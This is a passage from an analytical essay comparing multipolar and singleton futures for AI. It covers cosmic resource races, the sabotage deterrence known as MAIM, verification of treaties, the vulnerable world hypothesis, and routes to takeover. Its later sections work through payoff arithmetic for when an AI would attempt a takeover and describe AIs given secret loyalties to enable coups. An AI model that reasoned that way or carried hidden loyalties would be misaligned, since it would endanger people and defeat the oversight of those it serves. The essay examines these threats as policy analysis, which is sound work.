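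This model assumes that nobody can keep anything without fighting for it, which is far from true today. States spend only about 2% to 3% of world output on their armed forces, largely because conquest is difficult and rarely profitable. If attackers could capture only 5% of all resources, then under the same formula the waste would be below 5%, however many rivals there were.

Hanson's frontier is closer to this milder case. He assumed that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so colonists would race for unclaimed oases rather than occupied ones. But he allowed that long-distance weapons might be able to destroy an oasis using few resources, even if nobody could capture it. Seeds and colonies would then have reason to hide and to choose unpredictable destinations. A civilisation that wanted to stay in one place and enjoy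 itself would be an easier target than one that kept moving. It might still be safe, since an attacker gains little by destroying a place it can't capture, unless it fears what the inhabitants will do later.

### Expanding first and spending later

Selection acts on what agents do, and agents with very different values may have reason to act the same way. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have both argued along these lines that competition need not favour empty values.

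A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people can copy the probes of one that only wants to expand, and add an instruction to stop and build happy societies once there is nowhere left to claim. The instruction takes up very little memory compared with the star maps and industrial designs the probes already have to carry. Even if it slowed them by one part in a billion, they would be only ten light-years behind after a journey of ten billion light-years. Similarly, in the example of the two lineages, a spender that waits until the thousandth generation to start spending is exactly as large as its rival at that point.

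*Should we expect the future to be good?* reconstructs and then criticises Christiano's version of the argument. Christiano wrote, "What natural selection selects for is patience." People who care about the distant future save more and work harder to influence it, so he expected them to have more influence in the long run than people who care only about their own near future. He thought this would be good, because most people's long-term values seemed to him only modestly worse than his own.

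The critique tests this with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. If x is a group's share of the population, f the rate at which it spreads and f̄ the average rate for everyone, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A group's share of the population rises when it spreads faster than average and falls when it spreads more slowly. Suppose that 1% of people are patient and altruistic and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. After ten units of time, the altruists make up about 60% of the population. Now suppose that another 0.2% start out as fanatics, who care just as much about the distant future but want something terrible, and that they spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share then peaks at about 20% and declines, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

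The rates are invented, and even according to the critique, no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage for good. But the example still shows a limit of Christiano's argument. If patient groups win, values other than growth can survive competition, but they need not be good values. What the future contains then depends on which patient groups existed near the start and how much they controlled.

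Patient altruists may also be slow to act. Someone who cares about trillions of future people, and knows how little she understands about what would be good for them, has reason to avoid drastic and irreversible steps that a person with only short-term goals may take without much thought. This objection is weaker for space colonisation than for politics on Earth, because an altruist can claim a distant star now and decide later what to do with it.

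Waiting has other drawbacks. To keep up, the patient civilisation has to burn oases just as its rival does, so it saves only its share of what remains. Its colonists also have to hold on to their purpose for perhaps a million years without acting on it. Error-correcting copies of the kind that could preserve a permanent ruler's goals would help a great deal. But selection at the frontier works against anyone who stops early because, as Hanson pointed out, colonists who give up too easily when they fall behind leave few descendants near the leading edge.

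This matters less than it seems to, because a colony that stops racing loses its chance at the next oasis but keeps the one it has, as long as it can defend it. Growth-obsessed colonists could hold the whole frontier while people with other purposes occupied much of the space behind it. Whether that happens depends on how many colonists carry the instruction to stop and on what the racing colonists leave behind.

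### Property and the end of expansion

Hanson's race starts because nobody owns the oases ahead. If colonists held secure titles before they set out, they would have no reason to burn one star to reach the next a year sooner. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2008, when he predicted a race to burn the commons only if there was no central system of property rights to sell the universe to the highest bidder. But such titles are hard to agree on and enforce, and the kind of agreement they require could also stop the race by other means.

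Secure property would not stop selection completely. Owners who reinvest everything would still grow richer faster than those who don't, just as AI owners could outgrow human ones in a fast-growing economy. But an owner who never sells a galaxy keeps it, however rich others become. The owner's share of all property falls only while others can find or make new things to own.

Large holdings might help even without a universal system of titles. In a March 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted they would stay untouched for long but said somebody would have to work out a model. The geometry supports Dai's suggestion. If an owner controls a sphere 100 light-years in radius and has to burn only the outermost five light-years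 to keep rivals out, it uses up about 14% of the volume. The owner would also have to restrain its own colonists in the interior, so each region would need something like a local government.

Expansion into space also has to end, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a certain distance are receding too fast for any probe to reach. Once colonists have claimed everything within reach, there is no new territory left to compete for.

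How much they save by then depends on the length of their hops. Suppose they burn every oasis they use as a launching site and keep only those they reach on the last hop. If they travel from the centre to the edge in 100 equal hops, the last hop covers about 3% of the volume, compared with 87.5% if they take only two. They would probably save more, because seeds are worth less when few free oases remain, so sensible colonists would launch fewer of them. But with hops as short as Hanson assumed, much would burn before anyone had a reason to slow down.

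The end of expansion also limits the example of the two lineages. A lineage that doubled every generation would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (about 10^80) after about 266 generations, so no lineage can grow freely for a thousand generations. Selection can go on that long only if lineages keep replacing one another, as they do at Hanson's frontier, where nearly all the seeds die. In a fully settled universe, selection would have to work through war, theft, or trade in which the spenders gradually sell what they own. Strong defences would prevent much of this, and then a lineage could spend as much as it liked without being displaced.

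### Would the winners' lives be worth living?

Hanson wrote that frontier colonists' lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals today and most people through history. He thought the colonists would see this hardship as normal and could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging how an emulated worker feels by imagining oneself in its place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never again see the people they love, but a mind that competition has shaped for its job may not.

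Competition could change what digital minds experience in opposite directions. Assadi suggests that they might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of underperforming. An employer or a frontier colony would gain from whichever produces more output, and nobody yet knows which that would be. Bostrom worries that minds might lose consciousness altogether, in which case they would feel neither joy nor fear. That requires consciousness to use resources that a competitor could save by removing it, without losing any ability, and no one knows whether that is possible.

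The history of farming gives Hanson's reply some support. Farming spread without anyone choosing it and made people's lives worse for thousands of years, yet few would say that human history became worthless when it began. Later revolutions in technology made farming's effects easier to bear, but no such revolution would follow a frontier that forms after technology has stopped improving.

### Predictions and value judgements

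Much of the case for loss through competition is a prediction about engineering and politics. Hanson's race would consume most of what is worth having only if colonists travel in short hops, nobody owns the oases ahead, the race lasts for many generations, and colonists with other goals fail to join the race first and pursue those goals later. If even one of these conditions fails, the race is much less destructive. The argument is therefore a poor basis for claiming that *all* global scenarios are automatic losses, but a better one for claiming that many are, because several of the conditions could easily hold together.

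Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that each community can ignore its rivals. He suggests that someone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them can estimate its probability by multiplying the chances that each fails to appear. He gives no figures, but if the chance of no world government is 60%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case is also 60%, and the chance of no defensive advantage if both are absent is 50%, then the probability of an evolutionary future is 18%.

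He concludes that a person can be very confident that humanity will choose its future only if they are very confident that at least one of the three safeguards will exist. This is right, but the requirement is easier to meet than it may appear. Someone who gives each safeguard a 79% chance of appearing when the others have failed is left with about a 1% chance that all three are missing. And if patient agents can expand first and spend later, the future might turn out roughly as its founders wanted without any of the three. The chance that all three are missing would then no longer be a minimum for the chance that humanity fails to choose its future.

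Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He says only that competition permanently eroding humanity's potential is plausibly an existential risk. Calling the future he predicts a catastrophe also requires a judgment about what is valuable.

That judgement can change the answer completely. Suppose racers burn or occupy 99.9% of the Milky Way, and people who live much as we would wish keep 0.1%. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so these people have at least 100 million. If value rises in proportion to the resources that go into good lives, and the racers' own lives are worth nothing, 99.9% of the possible value is gone and this is an existential catastrophe. If it matters most that a rich and varied civilisation exists and lasts, and the number of copies matters much less, nearly everything important has survived. If the racers are happy and their happiness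 counts, little may have been lost.

People who hold the most demanding view of what makes a future good should expect to lose most of the value in ways other than competition too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best ones. On that view, a galaxy divided peacefully among contented property owners might fall nearly as far short as one whose resources were used up by competition. But the essay argues that a great future isn't necessarily very unlikely, since people can aim at a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

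## What would a survivable future without a dominant system need?

In his 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton abhorrent but conceded to Hanson that stable properties holding everywhere might be enough. He argued that any future that prevents slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people from using their computing power for certain things. A good government that covers only part of the universe can't do this, because a sadist elsewhere could fight off anyone who tried to rescue his captives.

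Yudkowsky left open who would do the stopping. He mentioned, but did not develop, the idea that agents could make binding agreements before anyone gains the power to take over, then enforce them by reading each other's source code or by continuous monitoring, though his own fallback was more centralised.

### When does a constitution become a ruler?

Yudkowsky proposed a constitutional operating system for uploads in which a majority vote would control the "root account", the account that can override every other user on an ordinary computer. In the same post, he gave a galactic operating system with a root account controlled by an 80% majority as an example of a singleton, even though majority control sounds like a federation of equals.

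He was right by Bostrom's definition if the root account can overrule any member on any subject. The world then has a single agency at the top, even if it rarely acts. The voters may disagree about nearly everything, and a bloc with slightly more than 20% of the votes can block every decision.

A narrower constitution is harder to classify. Suppose the root account can only return stolen property, stop members from claiming more than their share of space, and shut down torture. A system that allots space comes close to being a singleton, even though one that only stops torture does not. The rules for amending the constitution matter more than whether the system counts as a singleton. If 80% of voters can add new powers, they could create a full singleton in a single vote at any time. But if nobody can amend the constitution, its mistakes are permanent.

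Uploads would also strain majority voting, because they can copy themselves. Suppose 10,000 uploads have one vote each, and one of them doubles its number of copies every month while the others make none. After 14 months it has 16,384 votes and a simple majority. Requiring 80% would delay its control of the vote by only two months. The constitution would have to limit copying or give each family of copies a fixed number of votes.

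### What has to hold

The ways a shared future can go wrong suggest four conditions for surviving it. The most obvious is that no member can destroy the rest. Suppose ten powers can each kill everyone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so through malice, panic or error. The chance that everyone survives a century is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With a thousand such powers, the chance of surviving a single year is also about 37%.

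Someone also has to enforce property or other rights for those who can't defend themselves, since humans will probably be among them. The race for unclaimed resources needs some limit too, or the powers may use up most of what they are competing for.

Finally, the arrangement has to survive changes in relative power. Political scientists have long seen such changes as a cause of war, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a country would win a war today with probability p₁, but only with probability p₂ if it waits. Suppose also that war destroys a fraction c of everything, and that in peacetime countries end up with shares that match their strength. The country then gains by attacking now if

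p₁ × (1 − c) > p₂.

If a country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, a country whose rival is twice as strong has a one-in-three chance. If the rival is about to become sixteen times as strong, that chance will fall to one in seventeen. Fighting now, even if the war destroys half of everything, leaves the weaker country with an average of 17% of the original total, compared with 6% if it waits. The rival could prevent the attack by promising a larger share later, but only if the weaker country has some reason to believe the promise.

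A shared future may have to survive more than one transition. James Miller, an economist who took part in the 2008 debate, suggested that Hanson was describing the period after ems arrive and Yudkowsky the period after an intelligence explosion. If the two events are far apart, both could be right, and a peace that ems had built among themselves would later have to withstand the arrival of much faster minds.

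How these conditions come about also matters. A proposal that works only if governments do something extraordinary is a plan, but it doesn't refute the claim that global scenarios are lost by default.

### Ordinary law and narrow tools

Hanson's plan to bring AIs under existing property law does best on that score, because people already enforce that law for ordinary reasons.

But property law works within a country because the police are stronger than any thief. A family can grow far richer than its neighbours without starting a war because the state is still stronger than all of them. Countries have no such authority above them, and in 1914 Europe's powers went to war despite extensive trade and investment in one another. Existing law also doesn't settle who owns the stars. Hanson's proposal would therefore help the powers live together only if something else kept the peace among them.

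Hanson might answer that fear exaggerates the problem. In 2008 he wrote that governments overestimate both the advantage of moving first and the harm of letting others lead, and he pointed to a "vast graveyard" of wasteful projects that they justified as technology races. If he is right, a country considering a preventive attack may be setting p₂ much too low, though that mistake can still start a war.

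Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed changing the AIs themselves. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people can get superhuman abilities from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge and another check the design, without either having plans of its own for the world. He thought AI research could be split up in the same way, so improving AI would not require a single self-improving agent.

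Bounded AI services would help protect the rights of the weak, because humans would own the services and the services would have no goals of their own. They would do much less to prevent harm by humans. A government could use them to design a plague or a fleet of probes, and automated research could shift the balance of power between countries just as quickly. Customers may also want more than bounded services. Letting an AI run a whole project saves a firm the trouble of dividing up the work, so competition pushes developers towards the long-running agents that Drexler wanted to show were unnecessary.

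### Mutual sabotage

If no authority can keep the peace, the powers might keep it by threatening each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI powers can already do this. Suppose one country races to build a superintelligence. If it loses control of the AI, its rivals may die along with everyone else, and if it keeps control, they will be at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a country that expects sabotage has less reason to try. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

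Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performs worse than expected and nobody is sure why. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

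The argument holds only if sabotage is easier than protection. A country could bury its data centres, but construction might take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished, and hackers and disloyal employees would remain a threat afterwards.

MAIM might emerge without a treaty because countries pursue their own safety, which is important evidence against the view that a shared future is lost by default. But Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping it stable would take deliberate work. They want countries to make the ladder of attacks common knowledge, build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reach an understanding not to fortify their projects. They model this understanding on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited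 missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as one option but points out its limits. Sabotage could escalate into military conflict, and it would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. If projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

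Sabotage is better at delaying superintelligence than at preventing it, because countries can keep trying. If rivals detect and wreck 95% of attempts to build a superintelligence, and countries make twenty attempts, the chance that all twenty fail is only about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that letting AIs improve AI autonomously at full speed would lead to loss of control by default, so even one success could be fatal. They hope countries will use the time the standoff provides to agree on inspections, and don't intend it to last for decades.

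For a while, MAIM could therefore prevent one power from gaining a decisive lead, and it responds directly to the danger of sudden shifts in strength. It does nothing for people who have no means of sabotage. It also doesn't limit the race into space, where an attacker might need years to reach a project it wants to disable.

### Better shields

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours making attacks fail. He first set out his view in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he complained that too many plans for saving the world give a few people extreme power and hope that they use it wisely. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls his alternative "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should develop technology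 quickly, but prioritise technologies that protect over those that harm. Protective technologies would include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that is hard to hack.

Good enough defences would meet several of the conditions without any central authority. Nobody could destroy the rest, and the weak would not depend on a protector. How weak a community could be and still be safe depends on how much more an attacker must spend than the defender. A community with 1% of its rival's resources is safe only if every dollar it spends on defence costs an attacker more than $100 to overcome. If the rival's resources then double, that figure rises to $200. So defences can keep a community safe through some changes in relative power, but not unlimited ones.

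It's far from clear that technology will favor defense. Hendrycks and colleagues see a strong attacker's advantage in both bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Firms that build weapons and firms that build defenses will also have access to similar AIs. Some defensive technology will sell well without special effort, since buyers want protection from hacking. But private buyers will pay for too little clean air in public buildings, because it benefits everyone who enters.

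Strong defences protect the weak from outsiders, but they also make it harder for outsiders to protect minds trapped in a star system from their own rulers, as in Yudkowsky's example of the sadist. Enforcing those minds' rights requires someone who can get past the defences.

According to Bitcoinist, Buterin would support a more centralised plan, a "soft pause" button for industrial-scale computing hardware, if he became convinced that making people legally liable for harm was not enough. Chips in the most powerful machines would need weekly signatures from several international bodies. The bodies could withhold signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if an AI threat was getting out of control, but they could not use the button to tell anyone what to compute. This resembles the narrow constitution described above, because bodies that have to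 agree would hold a power to forbid one thing everywhere. The button would work only if nobody had a large stock of chips without the lock, and getting every chip maker to install one would count as a special effort.

### Promises that hold

Threats and defenses both leave the powers with reasons to mistrust one another. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs could remove some of the reasons AIs and humans have to mistrust each other.

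An AI that copies itself would double its votes under Yudkowsky's voting system, but under their proposal the copies would have to share the original's savings. A legislature could therefore let AIs own property with much less risk of accidentally handing them the government than if it let them vote.

The difficulty is that relative power will change. Suppose humans have a 90% chance of winning a conflict with AIs today but only a 10% chance in twenty years, and a conflict would destroy a tenth of everything. By the earlier formula, humans get 81% on average by striking now and 10% by waiting. Giving AIs rights today changes this calculation only if it also gives humans reason to trust what AIs will do in twenty years. Trade could provide some of that reason if each side keeps producing things the other needs, and so could courts that both sides had used for a long time. But legislatures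 would have to act before AIs were strong enough to demand anything, and governments rarely do that for a group that can't vote.

Treaties between countries face the same problem of trust. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development. The abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, are the ones that armed forces want, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and do the same.

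How good would verification have to be? Suppose a country faces Yudkowsky's choice between 10 for sharing and 1,000 for taking everything, and gets nothing if inspectors catch it cheating. If d is the chance that they do, cheating pays on average as long as

(1 − d) × 1,000 > 10,

so inspectors have to catch more than 99% of attempts. If progress is smoother and successful cheating brings only 15, catching slightly more than a third is enough. This means that a treaty is hardest to keep in the kind of world where it matters most, one in which a single discovery could decide everything. In the smoother world that Hanson expected, even mediocre inspectors could do the job.

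Inspection may also improve. A human who inspects a rival's AI project may learn its secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending AIs to analyse the code on site and report only whether the facility is building a forbidden kind of model. Each side would have to trust the inspecting AI, and the method can't find undeclared facilities.

A treaty could in principle cover all four conditions, including ownership of distant stars, but someone would have to be able to enforce it against its strongest member. If the other members can do so together, the world stays multipolar. If a separate body has enough force to do so alone, the members have created a world government. If nobody can enforce it, the treaty lasts only as long as the strongest member supports it.

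Agreements in force in October 2026 do little to provide any of this. No treaty limits the capability of the AI a country may build or gives foreign inspectors access to its data centres. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves out national defence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or any other celestial body, but countries disagree about whether a company may own what it mines there, and there is no international police force to stop a race. The nuclear inspections that many countries accept are a better model, though nuclear materials are much harder to copy than software.

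### The vulnerable world

All of these proposals assume that a world of many powers can prevent its own destruction if the main players behave sensibly. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) challenges this assumption. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it cannot be uninvented once drawn.

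Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and they could not have kept the method secret because physics students would have rediscovered it. If one person in a million wanted to blow up a city and no threat could deter them, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

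He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of an existential catastrophe, which he addresses in a separate version of the hypothesis.

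Bombs that are easy to make are only one kind of vulnerability. A weapon might favor whoever strikes first so strongly that even peaceful governments feel forced to use it. Millions of people might each gain a little from doing something that ruins the world when enough of them do it, as in a much worse version of global warming. A technology might have a hidden danger that nobody notices until it is too late. Bostrom notes that a race to superintelligence could belong in the same category as the first-strike weapon, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

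He doubts that making people more peaceful would reduce the risk much. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one willing killer or a hundred thousand to devastate civilisation, so he spreads his guess about the number needed evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing killers lowers it by only about 0.3 powers of ten (log₁₀ 2). If the guess spans three to six powers of ten, the halving reduces the risk by 5% to 10%, which matches his rough estimate.

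He concludes that a general solution needs extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. His example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AIs watch the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

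If Bostrom is right, the earlier proposals have a serious gap. Courts and savings give most people a reason to behave, but someone who wants to kill everyone, themselves included, doesn't care about either. MAIM deters governments but not individuals with cheap weapons, and shields help only if somebody can invent them. A treaty could address the gap only if it required every country to police its own people closely.

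Bostrom wants governance that can reliably prevent great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst misuse of shared resources. He says it need not make states cooperate on much else, so the hypothesis doesn't necessarily require a singleton that runs everything. He allows that a single dominant superpower could provide this governance, but so might several strong institutions. Such governance is very close to Yudkowsky's stable properties that hold everywhere. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, but thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it isn't.

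Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objected that Bostrom looked for new benefits of strong governance without looking equally hard for new drawbacks. He also said that nobody had shown him data showing that small groups become more destructive over time. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. By Sandberg's measure, nuclear weapons are roughly as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also cited lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law.

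The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that mass murder is steadily getting easier. It is weaker evidence about the urn, because a single discovery could make mass murder easy and earlier data would show no sign of it. Sandberg's point about support teams may also stop holding if AIs can do the work of the chemists, engineers and technicians that a heavy weapon now requires. A lone killer could then have a large team without recruiting anyone who might object.

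## Is control by one system any safer?

Yudkowsky wanted a singleton because he thought a shared future would be wasted, but he expected most singletons to be no better. In 2008 he told Hanson that AI projects that adopt their founder's favourite political doctrine as a goal would destroy the world, because people that careless would not get even that goal right. In his view, then, both kinds of future are lost by default, but careful work in advance could save the one controlled by a singleton.

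*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) includes several singletons among the ways humanity could lose its future. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals could cause a "bang", which is sudden extinction. A religious or ecological movement that came to rule the world could cause a "crunch", in which people live on but never develop further. A "shriek" is an advanced civilisation that achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. It could come from one upload that makes itself superhuman and stops others from doing the same, or from a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own tastes on the world. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial probability. Crunches and shrieks both count as existential catastrophes, even though people might live comfortably after them.

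### An AI with goals nobody intended

Bostrom imagines telling a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Yudkowsky's payoffs, 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking over, explain why an AI might do something like this if it has nanotechnology and nobody else does. When he restated the argument to Hanson, he attached the conditions that the AI doesn't think in anything like human moral terms and hasn't already bound itself by a treaty.

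The numbers also depend on what the AI wants. They measure how much it values each outcome, which may differ from how much it would own. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value a hundred times the resources roughly a hundred times as much, so 10 and 1,000 are reasonable figures for it. An AI that only wants to keep one factory running can get nearly everything it wants by trading, so its payoffs might be 10 and 10.1. The figures also apply only if the AI's goals concern the state of the world after the takeover. An AI that cares only about finishing today's task, or about never breaking the law, has no use for the extra resources.

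Under Yudkowsky's payoffs, if a failed takeover gets an AI nothing, the AI should attempt one whenever its chance of success is above 1%. More modest goals would make it more cautious but would not always stop it. Suppose the AI that wants to keep its factory running sees a 5% chance that people will shut it down if it trades peacefully. It would still gain by attempting a takeover if its chance of success were above 95%. So modest goals protect people least when the AI's advantage is overwhelming, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

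Hanson replied that if an "unfriendly" AI is by definition one that sees itself in a total war, then of course it would fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined the word. The complaint is fair, because the payoffs show what follows from certain goals but not how often developers would end up with an AI that has them. If developers would usually get such an AI unless they took special care, most AI singletons are automatic losses. If they usually get an AI that does roughly what they ask, the people giving it instructions may be the greater danger.

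### People who seize power through AI

A coup can fail because too many soldiers and officials refuse to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AIs able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace them with AIs that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Somebody inside an AI company could give its models secret loyalties, which would spread to every army or ministry that used the models, and perhaps to later models they helped to build. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

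These routes suit different people. A president already commands an army and mainly needs it to obey without question, while the head of a company would have to subvert somebody else's army or build one. After taking over one country, the new ruler would still need a decisive strategic advantage over every other country to form a singleton. That is most likely if the coup takes place in the country with the leading AI project.

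A human dictator has one advantage over an AI that wants paperclips, which is that one person could not use up a galaxy's resources on his own enjoyment. Once he had everything he wanted, he could let others use the rest and lose almost nothing. His payoffs might look like those of the AI with the factory. But some people want worship, revenge or universal obedience to a creed, and having more subjects gives them more of what they want. Someone who takes power in a coup must also have been willing to stage one, so the average dictator would probably be worse than the average person.

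People who use AI to stage a coup might not end up in charge. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such plotters make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves, because the plotters have to trust the AIs and can't easily use people to check on them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government's AIs secretly have goals of their own, and that officers, auditors and rival agencies would catch three-quarters of such cases. The chance of an AI takeover is then 5%, but it rises to 20% if a plotter has shut these people out. The same commenter notes that if AIs conquered a country and handed it straight back to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

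### A totalitarian world state

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a tyranny could last. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan thinks that only a small fraction of this brutality was necessary to stay in power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the regime.

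Caplan argues that the communist regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep making the sacrifices that total control required, not because the regimes worked so badly. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers after Stalin's death, Deng Xiaoping moved towards markets after Mao's, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escaped his control. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler would have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars.

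He attributes the change of heart largely to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by cutting off contact, as North Korea has done, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind until its neighbours are able to remove it. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with.

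Having several powers isn't enough to prevent lasting totalitarianism. Caplan notes that a few totalitarian states could prop one another up, as in Orwell's *1984*, because none would make the others look bad. A larger number of independent countries would help, since it raises the chance that at least one will liberalise.

He doesn't expect better surveillance to make these regimes much more stable, because ordinary dissidents were already under control and the danger came from secret sceptics near the top. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of the party, and about drugs that would let a leader live indefinitely. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the usual ways such states have ended. A world state with loyal AIs might face none of these threats.

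Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. He also gives estimates for particular circumstances.

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, which parents control | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
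| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He says these figures are guesses. If the risk of lasting totalitarianism is 5% overall and 25% if only one country remains, he can't give more than a 20% chance to the number of countries falling to one. And although few writers are more hostile to world government, he leaves a 75% chance that one would not become a lasting totalitarian state.

But Caplan assumes the government begins democratically, since he expects world government to come about that way or not at all. Bostrom suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that with modern communications, nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. If he is wrong, the state would start out in the hands of whoever made the breakthrough, and 25% could be much too low.

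### What a good ruler could do

The main argument for accepting these risks is that one decision-maker can solve problems that many cannot. Suppose ten powers can each race for unclaimed resources. A power that races gains 2 but destroys resources worth 5, and all ten share that loss equally. Each power gains 2 and loses only 0.5 from its own decision to race, so it races whatever the others do. When all ten race, each gains 2 and loses 5, so all are worse off than if none had raced. A ruler that counted the whole loss would forbid the race, though an enforceable treaty could do the same.

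The same applies to protection against extinction, which Bostrom calls a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so each country has reason to let others pay.

A ruler with this much power needs the right goals, and people disagree about what those are. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an answer called "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves him better than doing what he said. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to rule something out. This should make it easy to block a future that nearly everybody would refuse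 to live in, and hard to impose a single way of life.

He also thought the idea would reduce conflict between AI projects. He told Hanson that two projects aiming for what humanity would want on reflection can cooperate far more easily than one aiming for libertarianism and another aiming for social democracy.

The proposal has serious gaps. People might still disagree after any amount of reflection, and the answer could depend on whose wishes the AI counts and the order in which it presents new facts to them. Nobody knows how to make an AI carry out such a calculation faithfully. Yudkowsky himself later wrote on the website Arbital that this was too complicated a goal for the first AI anyone tried to align.

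Hanson allowed that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the "total war" that creating one might require. He meant a conflict in which each side believes the other will accept only complete victory, so it never cooperates and puts everything into growing or fighting. In his view, a project that tells the world its AI will take over has declared such a war on everyone else.

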